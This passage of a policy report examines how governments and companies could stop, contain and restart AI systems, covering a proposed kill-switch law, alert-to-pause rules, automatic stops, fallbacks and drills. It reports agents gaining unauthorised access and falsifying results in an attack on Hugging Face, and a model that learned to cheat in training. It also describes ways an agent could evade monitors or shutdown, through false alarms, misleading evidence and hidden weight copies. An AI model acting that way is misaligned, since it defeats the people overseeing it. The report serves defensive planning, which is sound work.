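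The order also raised suspicion of political motives. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, and OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also delayed a model at the government's request later that month. But without a published standard for using this power, it is very hard for officials to show that they acted fairly.

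Some critics of the order did not object to the power itself. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the reasons for the order were very poor, but that the White House needs to be able to take a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency. In the Transformer opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight asked who should be able to take a model offline and on what evidence. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wants Congress to answer those questions.

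The administration has since moved towards more control but become only a little more open. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a framework for powerful new models that officials reportedly completed in August and declined to publish. The framework is voluntary in name, but after what happened in June, companies may not feel free to refuse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

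### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the US government explicit power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The bill would require developers above set levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop inference, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After a defined kind of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use these controls. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) reports that the secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators.

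The bill had not left committee by mid-September, according to Hall, and Perez's October survey lists it as not enacted. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, including its training and any modified versions under their control. It would not have given any public authority the power to order a shutdown, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

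A public power of this kind could be faster than a lawsuit, since the secretary wouldn't have to persuade a judge first. It would also give the decision to an official who answers for everyone at risk. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when building one is easy, because stopping costs them money and helps their rivals. The official would have more reason to order a stop than a company that bears only part of the harm.

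A faster order is useful only if officials know whom to send it to. If the bill had been law in July, nobody could have used it against the agents in Hugging Face's systems during the attack, because OpenAI hadn't yet recognised them as its own. The bill also covers only the company that operates the system, not the cloud providers or data centres it runs on, so it would do little about a copy running elsewhere.

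Officials may also stop the wrong system or act on weak evidence. Mark Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher who suggested chips that need a regular signal, told Hall that people might have to decide before they have all the information. To correct such mistakes quickly, the bill would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, with the order in force meanwhile. If the secretary admitted a mistake, the order could end after about a week, compared with almost 19 days for Fable 5. If the secretary stood by the order, the company would have to go to a federal appeals court.

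The requirement that an incident has already occurred probably protects against political abuse better than the review does. The June order was based on a demonstration by researchers, with no known victim, and might well have failed that requirement. But the requirement would also force an official who saw a catastrophe coming to wait for it to start. A law could allow earlier action on stricter terms, such as a short time limit and published reasons. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service, so a government could keep a disfavoured company's product offline for a long time after a real but minor incident.

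An AI system that seeks influence could manipulate the use of a stop power without controlling the official who holds it. It could send convincing evidence against a rival system, or flood the office with false reports so that a true one gets less attention. This risk is a reason to require officials to consult evidence from a source that no AI system under investigation can edit, though doing so takes time in an emergency.

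Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The remark in the article's title ends with the words "created in the US", and it is a serious objection to any purely national power. Britain could order a halt at data centres on its own soil or block a service for its own residents, but it couldn't switch off a model in Virginia. A domestic power could still be useful, because an agent running in a British hospital or power company may need stopping whoever trained its model. But a country that depends on foreign models has limited control over both stopping them and keeping them running. British customers lost Fable 5 in June because of an American order, and no British law could have kept it running.

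## Preparing in advance: triggers, drills, fallbacks and restart

People with the legal power to order a stop may still use it too late if they have to work out how during an emergency. In the timing condition, *N* + *D* + *A* < *H*, a plan mainly shortens *D*, the time to decide. In the worst version of the wholesaler example, the managers took 24 hours to decide, and their stop came 18 hours after the harm had become permanent. Suppose they spent that day arguing about the evidence, finding out who could suspend the agent and working out how to order stock without it, all of which they could have settled months earlier. If they had then needed only an hour to confirm that the agent had crossed an agreed line, the stop would have come after 25 hours instead of 48, five hours before the harm became permanent.

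Early decisions also hold up better against persuasion and pressure to avoid losses. In an emergency, the losses from stopping the agent are immediate and certain while the harm from letting it continue is only probable, so managers may give the losses too much weight. In a quiet month both are hypothetical, which makes them easier to compare fairly. The agent also hasn't yet argued against being stopped, provided that nobody asks it to help write the plan.

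People can still ignore a plan, as most pilots ignore the rule on unstable landing approaches, but it is harder to ignore if the AI system stops whenever people fail to decide.

### Choosing the trigger

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among AI companies to escalating a risk. They urged governments to agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

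Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale of warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift. The level depends on where these behaviours appear and how much harm they do.

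| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
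| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections that don't work, and large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents acquired access without permission, falsified some of their results and harmed an outside company, which is closer to level 4. A committee that had to agree on the level before acting could lose hours. The scale is more useful for tracking changes in the general danger than for deciding whether to halt a particular system.

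To halt a particular system, people need a trigger they can check quickly. OpenAI is developing triggers for attempts to get past a security boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to get round another company's security. Staff can check most of these against network records. It is much easier to establish that an agent reached the internet from a closed environment than that it is scheming. The wholesaler could pause its agent whenever it uses a credential that isn't on an approved list, whatever explanation the agent gives.

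Governments also have to decide which emergencies to prepare for, and they usually rank them by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this works badly for AI because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. They propose choosing a wide range of scenarios, rating each of a government's capabilities against every scenario, and deciding what to improve. For example, the ability to reach every large data centre's operator within an hour would help whether the cause was a rogue agent, a stolen model or a human attacker. The method has been tested only in a pilot covering four severe kinds of threat.

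### From alert to pause

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning sign and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show, within 30 minutes of being notified, that the alert is false. Its monitoring system reads models' written reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify people within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts reach someone at any hour.

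Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 of every 100 severe alerts are real. Within half an hour, responders show that 60 are false and 5 are real. They remain unsure about the other 35, which include 3 real ones. If they stop only the runs they know are dangerous, those other 3 dangerous runs continue. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause 40 runs and catch all 8 dangerous ones, but 32 of the pauses are unnecessary.

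If everyone meets these targets, a pause comes within about an hour of the first sign. That is quick compared with the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took up to 13 hours to get from their first command to administrator access. But it is too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in seconds, so agents still need limits on what they can do without approval.

The rule also depends on people following it when a release is due. OpenAI says it will specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify other companies and approve a restart. It will probably matter whether those people are also responsible for meeting the release date.

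### Automatic stops and false alarms

OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people alerted don't respond within a short time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the eventual aim as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These procedures were still under development in August.

Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops to circuit breakers, such as rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast and systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. He thinks they suit accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, because breaking the connection ends the problem and operators can restore the connection soon afterwards. For a system that deliberately resists, he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps that people authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified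 that the threat is contained.

Whether a stop should be automatic depends largely on the cost of a false alarm. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are real, *h* the harm that an immediate stop prevents compared with waiting for a person, and *c* the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping automatically is worthwhile if

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*c*, which is the same as *h*/*c* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the number of false alarms for each real one. In the earlier example of a million daily sessions, a monitor that flagged 1% of harmless sessions raised about 1,050 false alarms for every real one. If a needless pause costs £5, pausing automatically is worthwhile when an immediate stop prevents more than about £5,250 of harm in each real case. If each stop would shut down a hospital's systems at a cost of £1 million, it would have to prevent more than £1 billion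 of harm in each real case. With a monitor that flagged only 0.01% of harmless sessions, the hospital figure would fall to about £10.5 million.

Companies can therefore automate small, reversible pauses even with a mediocre monitor, but should leave large shutdowns to people. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion about shutting down power grids and other critical infrastructure, where a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. He makes an exception, with an extremely high threshold, for cases where people may no longer be able to order the shutdown themselves.

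An automatic stop also can't respond to what the monitor misses. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, giving it ten attempts to detect each one. It never caught 20 of them and reliably caught only 8. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

### When the safety system is the target

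Triton, malicious software found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, attacked this kind of protection. A plant's safety system has sensors, controllers and valves that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Perez notes that the controllers responded to Triton by going into a failed safe state, which halted the plant.

Such a design protects a plant by halting it when the safety equipment fails, but it also lets anyone who can disrupt that equipment halt the plant. Gruetzemacher recommends the same default for AI, so that a system disconnects if its circuit breaker is compromised. This is sensible for an agent in a test. But if the agent runs a city's water supply, an attacker could cut off the water by damaging the breaker, so the operator would first need another way to run the pumps.

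People also misuse stops that work properly. Perez notes that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. An influence-seeking agent could set off many harmless alarms so that tired staff might make the monitor less sensitive, and the agent could then do something worse undetected. A company could make this harder by requiring someone outside the monitoring team to approve any loosening of a trigger.

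### Containing a system in the right order

A chemical plant has a fixed shutdown sequence because cutting the power mid-reaction can cause an accident. Engineers back the sequence up with several layers of protection. Operators respond to an alarm, an automatic system acts if they fail, and relief valves and physical barriers limit the damage if both fail.

Even so, operators have to interpret the alarm correctly. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, they attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with the pipes, and a gas release killed four workers. OpenAI's staff also had a familiar explanation in June 2026, because the agents were supposed to be hacking. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one. An AI company could give its researchers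 the same right and require someone to answer them promptly.

When a train stops on the line, the train behind may hit it. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and to lay small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who heard one go off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Connected AI agents could follow a similar rule. When the wholesaler stops its purchasing agent, the suppliers' agents should be notified and hold any large order until someone at the wholesaler confirms it.

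People who raise an alarm also need to know that someone has received it. When smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed down onto the track. Much the same happened at Clapham Common ten years later.

Stopping one part of a system can also release another. In July 2013 a crew parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down the engine, which also cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent would be to switch off a server that also runs the program limiting the agent's spending, while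 another copy of the agent keeps running elsewhere.

These precedents support planning the order of a stop, confirming each step and checking that what has stopped will stay stopped, but they apply only partly to AI agents. Engineers can define a safe state for a chemical reaction because they know its physics, whereas the safe state of an agent with orders and messages spread across several firms is much less clear. Railway controllers coordinate a stop, but nobody has that role for the firms that share an agent. A capable agent, unlike a train, could also learn about the plan and work around it, so the firm should keep the plan where the agent can't read it.

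The plan also has to cover evidence, because investigators need records and an urgent stop leaves no time to collect them. The simplest way to keep them is to copy the agent's records continuously to storage it can't reach, so that nobody has to choose between saving the evidence and stopping the harm. After the July attack, OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the internal model that did most of the damage. Preserving weights this way lets a company study a model later without leaving it in use.

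### Working without the AI system

A stop is easier to order when people can manage without the system. In the earlier example, stopping the system would cost the company $200 million and the possible harm is a $1 billion loss, so the company should stop it only if the probability of harm is above 20%. A fallback that cut the cost of stopping to $50 million would lower that threshold to 5%.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep a minimum service going during an AI stoppage. A hospital would still have to sort patients by urgency, for example, and a bank would still have to authorise payments. He found no such duty in existing AI laws or in the older rules on keeping essential services running, which cover emergencies and recovery but don't require organisations to be able to work without AI. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close by directing the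 Homeland Security secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare a backup or an earlier version of the system, but an earlier version is still AI and might share the fault.

Perez also wants regulators to have such a plan, so that they can act without relying on the systems they may have to stop. For machines that an agent controls, such as a connected oven, he proposes a clearly marked manual switch that anyone present can use without a password.

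Gruetzemacher similarly argues that national leaders will be more willing to shut down networks or power stations if they know that people will still have food and medicine. He suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. He also thinks such preparations could deter an AI system from trying to take control, because it would expect people to carry out a drastic shutdown. This claim about deterrence is more speculative, since it assumes that the system weighs its chances accurately and isn't desperate.

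A written fallback is of little use if nobody has practised it, especially where staff have lost the skills it requires. The wholesaler could have its staff place orders by hand one day each month, which would also keep its contact lists up to date.

### Conditions for restarting

The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service is a good model for ending a stop, because it depended on evidence that the fault was gone, and a public body judged that evidence. The US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. It lifted the order 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software and the regulator had reviewed the design and specified new training. Each aircraft still needed the required corrections before it could fly.

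Perez found no AI law or policy that specifies who may approve a return to service after a stop, or on what evidence. The staged return of Claude Fable 5 did depend on a fix, but the government and Anthropic worked out the terms as they went along.

Containing a system doesn't make it safe to restart. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting restrictions before removing the threat puts people back where they began. In his most extreme example, a hostile system has hidden pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once people relax. No one has reported anything like this, but OpenAI had a much simpler version of the problem in July, when it resumed testing with its agents' habits unchanged.

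Gruetzemacher proposes restarting in a "safe mode", with limited functions, while people check that the threat has gone. OpenAI has since taken a similar, more cautious approach. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Before resuming that run, the company wanted to use smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It didn't say how much evidence would be enough, and it will judge that evidence itself.

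A wholesaler's restart conditions could be simpler. Before the agent runs again, someone must have identified the cause, and the firm must have replaced every credential the agent could use. The agent would then start with a low spending limit. Nobody whose sales target depends on the restart should be the one to approve it.

### Limiting what the plan has to handle

Emergency plans can help only while people are still able to regain control. Gruetzemacher sorts the cases where this is possible but extremely costly into three classes, by the response they call for:

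- Class 0 needs nothing more drastic than action at a single data centre.
- Class 1 calls for restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network.
- Class 2 calls for the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, with catastrophic side effects.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of response once the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the response would cause. This is a useful check on overreaction, but by then the damage from the incident could be permanent. Officials would instead have to compare the damage a response would cause with the damage they expect if they don't act. To do that, they would need to detect the incident and verify what is happening, which his framework doesn't cover.

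No response plan would help where regaining control is impossible, so he proposes changing the world in advance to make it possible, even if it meant losses. For example, autonomous robots could need regular permission from a system that people control, with the check built into the robots' hardware. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no computer can bypass. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so people wouldn't have to outwit the AI.

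Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is mostly about what to do before an incident. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, drew 12 scenarios from a review of 130 works and grouped them by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt. The groups range from events too small to count as a national emergency to human extinction.

Apollo argues that nobody can yet measure AI capabilities well enough to base rules on them, so organisations should control three things they can already see: the setting in which they use the system, what it can do there, and what it is permitted to do. The wholesaler might conclude that its agent needs to read suppliers' prices and draft orders, but doesn't need to hire contractors or pay a new supplier without approval.

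Apollo also warns of a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access that a single malfunction could cause a catastrophe. Each later change to the system or its use then carries some risk of catastrophe. If 100 changes each carried an independent 1% chance, the total chance would be 63%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 10%. Apollo concludes that people would eventually lose control unless their countermeasures kept succeeding. That is right if the risk per change stays roughly constant, but people might get better at making changes safely. If the risk began at 1% and halved with each change, the total would never exceed 2%.

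### Practising the plan

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers practise their emergency procedures regularly. The Institute for Security and Technology has held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about what losing control of an AI system would involve.

Discussions like these can show that two departments each expect the other to act, but they can't measure how long a stop takes. To measure that, the wholesaler has to actually stop its agent. It could do so one afternoon without warning, time each step, run the fallback and then follow its own restart conditions. Some drills should combine difficulties, such as a weekend, an absent manager and a false record.

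Drills are a better test of the people overseeing an agent than of the agent itself, since an agent that recognises a drill may behave better than it would in a real emergency. OpenAI's plan partly allows for this by testing the controls themselves. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its monitoring works, and is developing AI tools that try to break out of its closed environments. It is also building a way to halt tests company-wide by type of agent or task, which would suit a timed drill.

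### What companies and governments have committed to

Most of the measures that people have proposed or adopted since July 2026 have no legal force.

| Measure | Legal force | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| A stop button in high-risk AI systems (EU) | Binding | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| A duty to keep every part of an agent stoppable | None | Perez's proposal |
| A duty to keep essential services going without AI | None | Perez's proposal |
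| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Company policy | Announced in August 2026 |
| Evaluators inside AI laboratories | Voluntary | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it |
| Agreed capability checkpoints | None | Heads of leading companies support the idea |
| The White House accord | None | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

Perez's first proposal would apply to every company that controls a point where an agent could be halted, from the model's developer to the cloud provider. Each would have to maintain a working way to stop its part and use it when ordered. They would also have to agree on a joint plan before anyone deployed the agent. This would address the main weakness of present law, which gives some people the authority to stop an agent and others the means, without connecting them. But it would be expensive for small firms, and the joint plan would need updating whenever a firm changed supplier.

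The proposals to slow AI development began in July, when 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed capability checkpoints, under which companies would agree not to pass a defined level of capability until they had met stated conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay the same day. A checkpoint is a trigger that companies agree on before they know who will reach it first, so it could ease the competitive pressure that makes each of them reluctant to stop alone. But it applies to building new models and does not settle who may halt one already running.

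Amodei also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Such evaluators could have made a difference at OpenAI in May or June, when the early warning signs appeared, though they would not have had the power to stop the tests. Perez points out that this arrangement would rest on contracts, not law, and he wants outside evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models and to get answers from regulators. From 2027, Connecticut will try a narrower scheme in which up to five approved organisations check models whose developers volunteer.

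Companies have sometimes paused work when their own tests revealed a problem. Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to cheat, and froze some of its training environments in April. It didn't disclose either decision until August. Also in August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, so it paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security rules. Development continued in more isolated conditions. These cases show that companies will accept some delay, but outsiders couldn't judge Anthropic's decisions when it made them.

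President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. It says each company should have four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may eventually make sense to make the steps law. The accord doesn't require companies to have a working stop plan, but an outside auditor could check whether they have one.

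None of these measures has yet been tested in an emergency. The most direct evidence that any of them helps is still OpenAI's own retrospective calculation of how its new monitoring would have performed in July.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework barely covers cooperation between countries, even though no single country could manage an incident that had spread across borders. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. If agents like OpenAI's had broken into a Chinese company, Chinese officials might have thought the United States had attacked deliberately, and a quick message could have corrected the mistake. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents, and for most of that time American officials would have had nothing to tell China.
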